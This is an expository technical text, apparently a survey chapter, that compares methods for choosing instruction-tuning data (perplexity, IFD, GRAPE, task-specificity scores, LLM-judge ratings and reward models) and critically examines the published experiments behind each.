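Liu and colleagues tested the highest-perplexity rule in 2023 while developing the DEITA models. They selected 6,000 samples from each of two pools. The better pool combined ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, which consist largely of conversations with ChatGPT and its answers. The weaker pool combined Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each selection and had GPT-4 grade each model on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 1.

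| Selection | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |

Selecting by perplexity did far worse than selecting at random, and the differences are much too large to be chance. In a separate comparison with the same budget, Liu and colleagues report random-selection scores of 5.82 on the stronger pool and 4.34 on the weaker one. Scores on the weaker pool therefore apparently vary by about 0.6, but perplexity lost 3 points there.

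Liu and colleagues looked into the cause and found that high-perplexity samples typically had very short answers. This follows from the averaging, as the example of "Six" showed. The short answers may also explain why the damage was worse in the weaker pool. FLAN converts standard language tasks into instructions, and many of its answers are a single word or label. A model trained on thousands of these answers learns to answer in one word, so it scores badly on a test where a judge rewards detail.

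The experiment therefore shows that the rule fails in a pool with many short answers, but it can't show whether surprising samples are good or bad when length is held constant.

Selecting the highest-perplexity examples works much better on reasoning data. In *DeGMatch* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues use this as a baseline, called MaxPPL, to choose 10,000 of about 93,000 worked solutions to maths problems. They train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on each method's selection and average its scores on eight maths tests.

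| Selection | Samples | Training tokens (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 10,000 | 117.2 | 57.9 |
| Longest solutions | 10,000 | 142.3 | 58.7 |
| DeGMatch | 10,000 | 86.9 | 60.7 |
| Whole pool | 93,000 | 561.2 | 58.8 |

This pool is much cleaner than Liu and colleagues'. It has one solution per problem, all written by one model, DeepSeek-R1, and an automatic check has confirmed them. The pool contains little garbled text, so high perplexity is more likely to indicate a hard problem.

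But length may again explain much of the result, this time in the other direction. The solutions with the highest perplexity average about 11,700 tokens, against 6,000 for a random draw, so the model trains on almost twice as much text. A fairer comparison would give random selection about 19,400 samples. Choosing the longest solutions, which needs no model, also scores slightly higher.

Length doesn't fully account for the scores either. DeGMatch selects samples whose effect on the model's weights resembles that of 50 examples of the target task. It gets the best score with fewer tokens than either rule. On programming data, training on the longest solutions scored 16.3% on LiveCodeBench, against 19.4% for a random sample. A perplexity rule that works mainly by finding long solutions could fail there too.

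### Selecting the most predictable answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, GRAPE, goes the other way and selects predictable text. It doesn't choose between instructions. It collects several answers to each instruction and keeps the one that the base model, before any instruction tuning, considers most probable:

$$y_i^* = \arg\max_{y \in R_i} p(y \mid x_i)$$

*R*ᵢ is the set of candidate answers to instruction *x*ᵢ. The model processes each candidate once, so scoring takes little compute if the candidates already exist.

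In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 coding, maths and logic instructions from the UltraInteract dataset. They collected roughly ten extra answers per instruction from six larger models, filtered them for correctness, and kept as many per instruction as the original dataset had. They compared GRAPE with the original answers, answers from the strongest of the six models (Llama 3.1 405B), and a random selection three times as large. The scores are averages over coding and maths tests.

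| Base model | Original answers | Strongest model's answers | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE won every comparison, but its 11.6-point lead over the original answers for Qwen may be overstated. Two of the nine scores behind the 45.1 are identical to those of the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error.

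None of these baselines draws the same number of answers at random from the same candidates. A second experiment does. Zhang and colleagues merged the open datasets behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 and kept the 350,400 instructions that had at least two different answers. They then trained each base model on the least probable, a random or the most probable answer to every instruction. (The results label the least probable answers "Highest", but the description of the baselines makes it fairly clear which they are.)

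| Base model | Least probable | Random | Most probable (GRAPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

The order is the same for all three models, which is good evidence that predictable answers helped here. Two of the six scores in each average are AlpacaEval win rates, which depend on an LLM judge. Without them, GRAPE still beats random selection by 3.2, 3.9 and 1.3 points.

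GRAPE's success doesn't contradict the MaxPPL result, because MaxPPL compares answers to different instructions, while GRAPE compares answers to the same instruction. When the instructions differ, high perplexity partly reflects how hard or open-ended each one is. When the instruction is fixed, differences in perplexity come from style, approach and mistakes. The best training set may well combine hard questions with answers that have low perplexity under the model.

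Answers can be too predictable to make good training data. A model's own answers are highly predictable to it, but Zhang and colleagues found that they made worse training data than the original answers. They tuned a copy of each base model, had it write answers, and trained a fresh copy on those answers. The average score fell from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral and from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute the drop to the model-written answers being less varied.

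GRAPE's rule favors short answers because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At a perplexity of 2, a 100-token answer is 2⁵⁰ times less probable than a 50-token one. Averaging over tokens removes this preference, but it can create another bias in long reasoning.

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token of a reasoning step is usually hard to predict, because the reasoning could go in many directions at that point. If this token has a log-probability of −6 and every later one has −0.4, a 10-token step has a perplexity of 2.61 and a 60-token step has 1.64. Averaging over tokens therefore makes text with long steps look more natural, even if the later tokens are equally predictable.

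To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues gathered 20 solutions to each of 800 maths problems, five from each of four models, and made different selections of five per problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on each selection and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students.

| Selection | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
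|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability (GRAPE's rule) | 59.4 | 15.8 |
| Random | 73.2 | 24.2 |
| Longest solutions | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| Highest, after correction for step length | 80.0 | 30.8 |
| Lowest, after correction for step length | 77.4 | 28.3 |

Here GRAPE's rule did much worse than chance. Wang and colleagues explain that it took too many solutions from one of the four models because that model writes longer steps than the others. To correct for this, they use a regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens lowers a solution's score, then remove that effect.

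Using the corrected score improves the results a great deal, but the solutions with the lowest corrected scores also beat a random draw, as the last row of the table shows. If predictability made the solutions useful, we would expect the lowest-scoring ones to do worse than random. The correction may help mainly by restoring a better mix of sources, in which case perplexity itself contributes little.

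### Perplexity of whole datasets

The broadest evidence for choosing predictable data comes from Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters and ten English datasets, mostly with 1,000 samples from each. They compared each dataset's perplexity under the base model with the change in benchmark scores after training.

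Lower perplexity was associated with larger gains for many models and tasks. It predicted the gains better than the average length of the texts or their similarity to the benchmark did. Harada and colleagues conclude that models benefit more from data in a familiar domain or style.

This correlation is between datasets, so it doesn't show that the most predictable samples within a dataset are the best. It also covers only ten datasets, and three of them are parts of FLAN, which lowered scores on most tasks. If FLAN's short answers gave it a high perplexity, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest they might, those three could account for much of the correlation. Harada and colleagues found only a modest link with average length, but an average can hide a few datasets with extremely short answers.

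### Measuring whether the instruction matters

IFD should avoid some of these problems because it compares how well a model predicts the same answer with and without the instruction. There is some evidence that it finds difficult instructions. *From Quantity to Quality* took 100 samples from the top 5% of IFD scores in the Alpaca dataset and 100 from the bottom 5%, and had ChatGPT rate the instructions. Those with high IFD got higher ratings for scope, complexity, depth and required knowledge, but lower ratings for clarity, so some of the difficulty may come from badly written requests.

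In Liu and colleagues' test, selecting by IFD beat random selection by a negligible 0.07 on the better pool and trailed it by 2.5 points on the weaker one. Judging by the first table in this section, one possible reason is that an answer that has little to do with its instruction gets an IFD just below 1, the range the rule ranks highest. A cut-off at 1 removes such an answer only if the instruction happens to make it less probable.

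Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, replace the comparison with no instruction by a comparison with other instructions. Their score applies to samples that have an instruction *I* and a separate input text *u*. A language model sees only the text and writes *K* alternative instructions for it, and the score measures how much more probable the answer is under the real one:

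$$\mathrm{TSS} = \log \frac{p(y \mid I, u)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid I_k, u)}$$

For example, the text might be the story of Beth's cookies and the instruction "How many does each person get?" The probability of "Six cookies each." was 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. If its probability averages 0.004 under alternatives such as "Summarise the story" and "Translate it into French", the score is ln(0.04/0.004), or 2.30. A vague answer that would suit most of the alternatives might have a probability of 0.04 under the original instruction and an average of 0.03 under the alternatives, for a score of only 0.29. Training on the vague answer would teach the model little about following instructions.

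Easy alternatives can inflate the score, so a second version, TSS++, compares the real instruction with the alternatives that fit the answer best. A highly specific answer can still be bad, so TSS++ also adds a bonus for predictable, low-perplexity answers.

Kadasi and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets with three models of about a billion parameters or less, and they report the sum of scores on four benchmarks. With 5% of the data, a version of TSS or TSS++ scored highest, ahead of random selection, in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model. Plain perplexity and IFD never came first. With 15%, the best method beat random selection in seven of the nine combinations, and perplexity and IFD were each the best method once.

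These results are weaker than they sound. The average gain at 5% was 0.70 on the sum, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. Kadasi and colleagues also compared six methods with a single random draw. If all seven were equally good, at least one of the six would beat the random draw six times out of seven, or in about 7.7 of the nine combinations. The eight wins for TSS and TSS++ at 5% exceed the five or so expected by chance, but the five wins at 15% do not.

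The training budgets may also have been unequal. Five of the eight wins at 5% went to variants that weight samples instead of discarding them, and according to the experiment's description, such variants train on the full dataset. The idea behind TSS is sensible, but these experiments don't establish that it selects better data than perplexity does.

### Languages, memorised text and the scoring model

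Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model assigns an English sentence and its Thai translation the same log-probability, −20. If the English sentence has 10 tokens and the Thai one has 25, their perplexities are 7.39 and 2.23. The Thai sentence looks much easier only because the same total is spread over more tokens. But a model pretrained on little Thai would assign the Thai sentence a lower probability, which raises its perplexity, so it could end up either higher or lower than that of the English sentence.

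Perplexity also varies by subject. Code repeats names and fixed phrases, so it is often easier to predict than a story. A single perplexity threshold for a mixed pool can therefore change the balance of languages and subjects, whether or not the developer intends it. Ranking samples within each group avoids this. The Thai-English project does this for its first training set, handling each source and translation direction separately and drawing a fixed number of samples from each cluster. The loss form of IFD avoids the token-count problem because the number of tokens is the same in both losses and cancels out.

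Memorised text, such as a famous speech or a solution that appears on many websites, has a very low perplexity because the model has already seen it. A rule that prefers predictable text will select it, even though it teaches the model almost nothing. IFD doesn't solve this, because both losses are tiny and their ratio can take almost any value. In the first table, the memorised text has an IFD of 0.84 and the good answer 0.69, so the IFD rule would choose the memorised text. A simple remedy is to exclude text below a minimum perplexity.

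All of these scores depend on the model that computes them, though perhaps less than expected. *Superfiltering* compared IFD scores from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with those from Llama 2 7B. On Alpaca, the two models gave their highest scores to similar kinds of request, mostly ones that need creativity or deep understanding. Both gave low scores to tasks that mainly involve following rules. *Superfiltering* suggests that the rankings agree because the models learned from similar text.

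Because of this agreement, a small model can score a large pool, which reduces the compute needed for selection. But if the same samples are difficult for both GPT-2 and Llama 2, IFD mostly describes the text and gives little information about what one model still has to learn. GRAPE is based on the opposite idea, that each base model needs answers suited to it. Its main experiments always train a model on answers selected for that model. Training Mistral on the answers selected for Llama would show whether the match matters or whether some answers are easier for any model to learn from.

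## Quality ratings from a strong language model

An LLM judge can detect that an answer is wrong, incomplete or off topic, while perplexity measures only how predictable the answer is. Training on the samples that a judge rates highest has worked in some experiments and done worse than random selection in others. Part of the difference seems to come from how the developer asks for the rating.

### From a prompt to a cut-off

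Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of filter for instruction data in *AlpaGasus*. They applied it to Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 samples with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For each sample, they sent ChatGPT the instruction, any input text and the answer, and asked it to rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5. The prompt asked for the rating alone on the first line, where a script can read it, and an explanation underneath. ChatGPT's ratings came in steps of 0.5, and Chen and colleagues kept the 9,229 samples (18%) rated 4.5 or higher.

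The order in which a prompt asks for the rating and the explanation can matter. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the rating can justify it but can't improve it. The GPT-4 prompt in Yu and colleagues' loop asks for the explanation first, so the judge can work through the answer before rating it.

The judge may also take off points for things the prompt didn't mention. ChatGPT described one comparison of commercial and investment banks as mostly accurate but gave it 4.0, partly because it could have included more specific examples, so the filter discarded it. A list of drinks that included milkshakes twice got 4.5 and passed the filter. When the whole answer was "No output required", ChatGPT couldn't evaluate it and so gave it the middle of the scale, 2.5. The script treats that rating the same as a 2.5 for a half-correct answer.

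Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source library that stores a reason with every sample it rejects, so developers can check what a filter removed. Its toxicity filter can also save money by calling an LLM judge only for samples that a small classifier scores as ambiguous.

### What the first filter achieved

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the selected examples, on a random set of the same size, and on the whole dataset. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 instructions from four test sets. In this comparison, the models trained on the selected examples did better than those trained on the random set or the whole dataset.

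They also ran four benchmarks that don't need a judge: MMLU, HumanEval, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic). The table shows the average of the four scores.

| Model | 9,229 random samples | 9,229 samples rated 4.5 or higher | All 52,002 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

The selected data beat the random draw on every benchmark at both model sizes, but only by about a point on average. It roughly matched the full dataset, which did better on MMLU and slightly worse on the other three tests. For the 7B model, training took 14 minutes instead of 80. The time saved is useful, but the benchmark results are much less impressive than GPT-4's clear preference for the filtered models would suggest.

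The filter also changed the mix of subjects. Chen and colleagues searched for the names of programming languages and found 718 coding samples. The filter kept 85 of them, or 12%, compared with 18% of the whole dataset. The 7B model trained on the filtered data did no better at coding than one trained on the full dataset, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this loss of coding data.

### Tied ratings

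Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept about 39,000 samples, so about 30,000 of them, or 57% of Alpaca, had a rating of exactly 4.0. The ratings don't distinguish between these samples, so a developer who could train on only 20,000 samples would have to choose more than half of them at random from this group.

Other prompts and judges gave even more ties. When the prompt asked about helpfulness instead of accuracy, ChatGPT gave 81% of the samples a 4.0. Claude 2, which rated accuracy in whole numbers, gave 80% of them the same rating.

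Liu and colleagues tested single ratings with a similar accuracy prompt while developing DEITA. To limit the cost, they had ChatGPT rate only 50,000 samples from each of their two pools, and they trained on the 6,000 it rated highest. The table shows MT-Bench scores.

| Selection | Samples to choose from | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | whole pool | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Single ratings from ChatGPT | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
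| Trained scorer | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained scorer | whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Longest answers | whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |

Selecting by single ratings did worse than random selection on both pools. The gap on the weaker pool may be chance, given how much the score for random selection varied there. But tied ratings can't explain a real loss, because they would only make the selection more random.

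This may be because the model is prompted to rate only accuracy, and short answers are easy to get completely right. In Chen and colleagues' data, ChatGPT gave "Good luck." full marks as a translation of "Bonne chance". If so, the one-word FLAN answers in the weaker pool, which may also have hurt selection by perplexity, would get high ratings too.

### Grading several versions side by side

The trained scorer in the table comes from Liu and colleagues' own method, Evol Quality, which avoids single ratings:

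1. Take 2,000 samples from Alpaca and have ChatGPT rewrite each answer five times in a row, asking it to make the answer more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions in one prompt and ask it to rank and score them.
3. Train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict the score from the instruction and one answer.
4. Use this smaller model to score the whole pool.

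A judge that rates one answer at a time has to compare it with some standard of its own, and most competent answers are "good, with minor faults" by any such standard. If it sees six versions together, it only has to compare them with each other. In one example, where the instruction asks for a book about a political movement of the 1940s, ChatGPT gave four versions of the answer 4.5 each when it rated them separately, but 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it rated them together.

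The judge in this example appears to have rewarded elaboration. The answers grow from about 30 words to about 120, but the extra words are mostly general praise. All the answers recommend the same book, and the two highest-rated versions leave out the first half of its title. A scorer trained on such examples could learn to reward elaboration too, which would explain why choosing the longest answers did almost as well on the weaker pool.

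Side-by-side scores also lose information about how good the original answers were. Suppose three versions of one answer deserve 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and three versions of another deserve 2, 3 and 4. If the judge only ranks the versions within each group, both groups get 1, 2 and 3, so an excellent answer and a poor one receive the same label. A scorer trained on these labels learns what rewriting adds, but much less about which original answers are good.

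On 50,000 samples, which is the fair basis for comparison, the scorer beats single ratings by 0.24 on the better pool and 0.85 on the weaker one. On the better pool, however, it only ties with random selection until it selects from all 300,000 samples. The small model's main benefit may therefore be its low cost. Scoring the whole pool with ChatGPT was too expensive, but a 7B model could score all of it and select the top 2% instead of the top 12%.

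### Rating unrelated samples in batches

A judge can also compare samples that have different instructions. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* proposes DataMaster, a system in which a language model reads a developer's request, inspects the pool and sets up a series of filters. In the last step, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rates ten samples per prompt. The prompt includes directions to compare the samples and use the full scale from 1 to 5.

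The model also generates the criteria for each task and their weights. For a maths dataset, these were mathematical relevance (35%), logical rigour (30%), instruction following (20%) and educational value (15%). A sample rated 5, 4, 4 and 3 on these criteria scores 4.20, and one rated 4, 5, 4 and 3 scores 4.15. These weights allow about 75 different totals, so ties should be much rarer than with a single rating from 1 to 5.

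The drawback of rating several samples in one prompt is that each score depends on the other samples. A mediocre answer looks good next to nine bad ones. If the judge graded purely by comparison, random batches of ten would add an error of about a third (1/√10) of the standard deviation in quality between samples. Including a few samples with known ratings in every batch would give the judge a fixed reference and reduce this error.

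DataMaster's selections beat random ones in all 18 single-domain settings, by 3.5 to 9.9 points. An ablation of its last step, quality rating, covered four of these settings and 18 benchmark scores. The full system did best on 16, and the version without quality ratings on the other two. Every test had checkable answers, so this is fairly good evidence that ratings help even when no judge grades the result. However, it comes from a single training run per setting, and the ablation didn't compare rating in batches with rating one sample at a time.

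### Comparing the reference with the model's answer

A highly rated answer may be no better than one the base model can already write. *IterSelectTune* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the base model answer each instruction. GPT-4 sees this answer next to the reference and scores both from 1 to 10. The instruction is "easy" if the model's answer scores higher and "hard" otherwise, including ties. This label records the sign of the gap score from Yu and colleagues' loop, but not its size.

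Running this comparison on a large pool would be expensive, so Song and colleagues train a small classifier to predict GPT-4's verdict. Each round works like this:

1. Sort the instructions into 100 clusters and take 100 from each.
2. Pick 400 of these 10,000, at random in the first round and by score afterwards.
3. Have the base model answer them, and have GPT-4 label them as easy or hard.
4. Train the classifier on the labels, and stop once it agrees with GPT-4 on more than 95% of a held-out set.

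The score for an instruction *x* combines the classifier's estimate *M*(*x*) that it is hard with its similarity *R*(*x*) to the closest instruction that GPT-4 has already called hard:

$$Q(x) = \alpha M(x) + (1-\alpha)R(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.5$$

The classifier imitates GPT-4 but reads only the instruction, whereas GPT-4 also saw the reference answer. The classifier therefore can't detect a bad reference answer attached to a difficult question. If Beth's problem looks hard, the classifier will accept it whether the stored answer is "Six cookies each." or "Seven cookies each."

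The 95% target may also be easier to reach than it sounds. After the first round, the method sends GPT-4 mainly instructions that look hard. If 95% of them are hard, a classifier that always predicts "hard" would be right 95% of the time.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on samples selected from a pool of 120,000, drawn equally from eight datasets. The model trained on a selected 20% of the pool beat one trained on the full pool on four of five test sets where GPT-4 graded the answers. It also did better on most of the benchmarks with checkable answers, but worse on MMLU and BBH. Performance fell when they increased the selection to 60%. These comparisons are with the full pool, so they don't show how much of the gain a random 20% would have achieved.

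### Length

A judge's bias toward longer answers varies with the judge and the question. Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a rephrased copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. AlpaGasus and DEITA both used ChatGPT as the judge, which was then a GPT-3.5 model.

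With the accuracy prompt, however, long answers got low ratings. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that GPT-3.5 had given most of the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca a rating of only 3.5, possibly because a long answer has more room for mistakes. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 still preferred models trained on these answers to models trained on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 rated highest. The results on standard benchmarks were less clear.

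| Model and pool | Benchmark | Highest rated | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | AlpacaEval | 2.69 | 3.16 |
| Llama 2 7B, Evol-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 4.32 | 4.09 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | AlpacaEval | 4.87 | 4.80 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | AlpacaEval | 4.91 | 7.13 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | MT-Bench | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | MT-Bench | 4.70 | 5.32 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | MT-Bench | 6.06 | 5.80 |

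The longest answers win four of the seven comparisons. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, without the later correction for length. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate of 4% has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, and only the Mistral result is large enough to take seriously. Evol-Instruct, whose samples are more complicated than Alpaca's, is one of the cases where ratings did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its data is better overall, so even imperfect ratings can find good samples in it.

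They also checked whether the judges, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, were simply rewarding long output. They prevented the models trained on highly rated or unfiltered data from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on the longest answers. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest answers. This isn't an ideal control, because forcing a model to keep writing may make its answers worse. In another test, they asked Mistral models for shorter or longer answers until the average lengths were close (143 tokens for the model trained on highly rated data and 158 for the one trained on the longest answers), and the judges' preference stayed the same.

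People also preferred the model trained on the longest answers to one trained on all of Alpaca, choosing it in 71% of 425 comparisons even though they were told to ignore length. These comparisons didn't include the model trained on highly rated answers. On benchmarks with checkable answers, training on either the longest or the highly rated answers improved on the base model by around one point.

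A developer can reduce length bias by ranking samples only against others of similar length, or by estimating how ratings change with length and subtracting that effect. Choosing the longest answers takes almost no computation, so it is a useful baseline. If selecting by rating doesn't work better, the ratings probably aren't worth the expense.

### Style over correctness

A judge can give a high rating to a wrong answer that is clear and confident. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on maths questions where one answer was right and the other wrong. With a standard prompt, it misjudged 14 of 20 cases, even though it could solve the questions on its own. The errors fell to 6 when it was asked to reason step by step before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and then used that solution as a guide.

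For Beth's problem, the judge would calculate that 96 cookies divided by 16 people is 6 before it saw the stored answer. A well-written solution that ends in "Seven cookies each." would then be much less likely to pass. The extra step adds computation to each rating, so it makes most sense for maths, code and factual questions, though running tests is better still for code.

Current models rarely fail at school maths, so the rate of 14 in 20 is out of date. The weakness could still appear on questions near the limit of what the judge can solve, which are often the ones a developer most wants to include.

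### Preference for familiar text

Judges may also favour answers written by themselves or by similar models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered their data too limited to be sure this was a real bias. One proposed explanation is that judges give higher ratings to text they can predict easily, whoever wrote it. If so, a quality rating would partly measure low perplexity under the judge, and selecting by it would favour conventional answers.

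This is a particular concern for DEITA's scorer, because ChatGPT ranked six versions of each answer after writing five of them itself, while another model wrote the original. If ChatGPT's rankings are biased toward its own style, the scorer will have learned that bias along with any real difference in quality. The bias would do little to separate good samples from bad ones in the better pool, which consists largely of ChatGPT's answers.

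ChatGPT rated 26% of GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions 4.5 or higher, compared with 18% of text-davinci-003's. GPT-4 was the better model, but its style may also have been closer to ChatGPT's, so the difference doesn't show whether the ratings reflect quality or similarity of style.

The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the answers, or to average the ratings of several judges. Chen and colleagues repeated their selection with Claude 2 as the judge. The resulting 7B model beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on three of four test sets, so the benefit didn't depend entirely on using ChatGPT as the judge.

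### Unstable ratings

A judge's verdict can change when the prompt changes slightly. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on two answers in both orders only 65% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only 46%. Judging every pair in both orders reveals these inconsistencies but doubles the number of judgments. Song and colleagues avoid the extra judgments for their training labels by putting the reference first in half of the pairs and second in the other half. Position bias then cancels on average across the dataset, but it can still make individual labels wrong.

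For single ratings, the developer can ask several times with different wording. SelectIT, one of the methods that DataMaster's developers tested against their own, lowers the average rating when the individual ratings disagree:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{r}}{1 + \alpha\,\sigma_r}$$

Here *r̄* is the average and *σ*_r the standard deviation. With *α* = 0.2, three ratings of 4 give a score of 4.0. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 have the same average but score only 3.1.

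Rating errors do more damage when good samples are rare. Suppose 10% of a pool is excellent, and a judge gives a top rating to 70% of the excellent samples and 10% of the others. The top-rated excellent samples make up 7% of the pool and the other top-rated samples make up 9%, so only 44% of the selection is excellent. If the developer rates each sample twice and keeps only those that get a top rating both times, that share rises to 84%, assuming the errors in the two ratings are independent.

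That improvement assumes the errors in the two ratings are independent. If the judge overrates responses with a confident tone, it will probably do so again, and averaging a hundred of its ratings won't help, though using a different judge might. Comparing ratings across similar samples can also help: if one sample gets a 5 and twenty very similar ones get a 3, the 5 is worth checking.

### When a judge also grades the result

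Most of these studies use one LLM judge to choose the data and a similar one to grade the trained model. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of real quality and a stylistic feature that users don't care about, and the two are independent and have equal variance. Selecting the highest scores then raises both by the same amount. If the model learns both equally well, its score from a test judge that uses the same criteria rises by twice the real improvement.

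The overlap between selector and judge is clearest in *IterSelectTune*, where GPT-4 labels the training data and later compares the finished models using the same prompt template. Chen and colleagues select with ChatGPT and grade with GPT-4, two models from the same company. They show GPT-4 the answers in both orders, which addresses position bias but not biases the two models share. Zhao and colleagues repeat their comparisons with PaLM 2, which is better, although judges from different companies can still both favor long answers.

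Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on benchmarks with checkable answers, as did DataMaster. But these benchmarks don't measure abilities like writing a good letter or giving useful advice.

Human comparisons can cover those abilities, but few exist. Chen and colleagues asked three people to compare their 13B model, trained on filtered data, with one trained on all of Alpaca. The filtered model won on 63 of 160 prompts and lost on 33, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This supports GPT-4's evaluation, but it doesn't show that selecting data by rating works better than selecting the same number of examples at random.

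Liu and colleagues compared random selection with DEITA's full method, which combines the quality scorer with a similar one for complexity and a filter for near-duplicates. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on DEITA's selection scored 6.46, against 5.84 for the model trained on randomly selected data. Human annotators preferred the DEITA model's answers on 34 of 100 prompts and the other model's on 23, with no clear preference on the rest. A difference of 11 among 57 decided cases could easily be due to chance.

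## Reward-model scores

Unlike an LLM judge, a reward model needs no carefully worded prompt and writes no explanation, so even a small one can score a large pool of examples with little compute. The usefulness of its scores depends on the preferences it was trained on.

### Training on preference pairs

The training data are pairs of answers to the same instruction, with a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely one answer is to win. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard form:

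$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability that the answer the annotator marked as better is preferred. If the right answer, "Six cookies each.", scores 1.3 and the wrong answer, "Eight cookies each.", scores −0.7, the difference of 2.0 gives the right answer an 88% chance of being preferred and a loss of 0.13. If an annotator had marked the wrong answer as better, the loss would be 2.13, and training would push the two scores towards each other.

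A developer could instead train the model to reproduce ratings from 1 to 10. The scores would then have a fixed zero and unit, but only if all the raters shared a standard. Comparing pairs of responses avoids this requirement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of DEITA, used pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* because they could not hold human annotators and language models to one standard.

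The drawback is that only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this constant can differ from one instruction to the next. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) selected better data across instructions when they also trained each instruction's mean score to match its average rating.

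A preference pair also doesn't record how much better the winner is. If the instruction is "Name a color of the rainbow", a label that ranks "red" above "green" is arbitrary, yet it counts as much as one that ranks "red" above a wrong answer. Malik and colleagues therefore test whether a reward model scores right answers higher than wrong ones, and by more than the right answers' scores differ from each other.

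Most of the labels used to train a reward model may not come from people. The Skywork team, for example, gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. Language models and earlier reward models labelled or filtered the rest, so its reward models could inherit the biases of LLM judges.

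### Choosing an answer or choosing a sample

One way to build a training set with a reward model is rejection sampling. A model writes several answers to each instruction, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains on the best. *Helios* (2025) describes a language model for the energy sector that was trained this way. Its developers trained a reward model on pairs, ranked the candidate answers to each instruction, and fine-tuned on the top few for five epochs.

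The same procedure works with other scorers. *RubricHub* (2026) scores each candidate against weighted criteria for that instruction, discards those below a threshold and keeps the best. *Marathoner* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks, keeps an attempt only if it passes every unit test. This left 40,820 attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K3, for training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. There is little reason to use a learned score where such tests exist.

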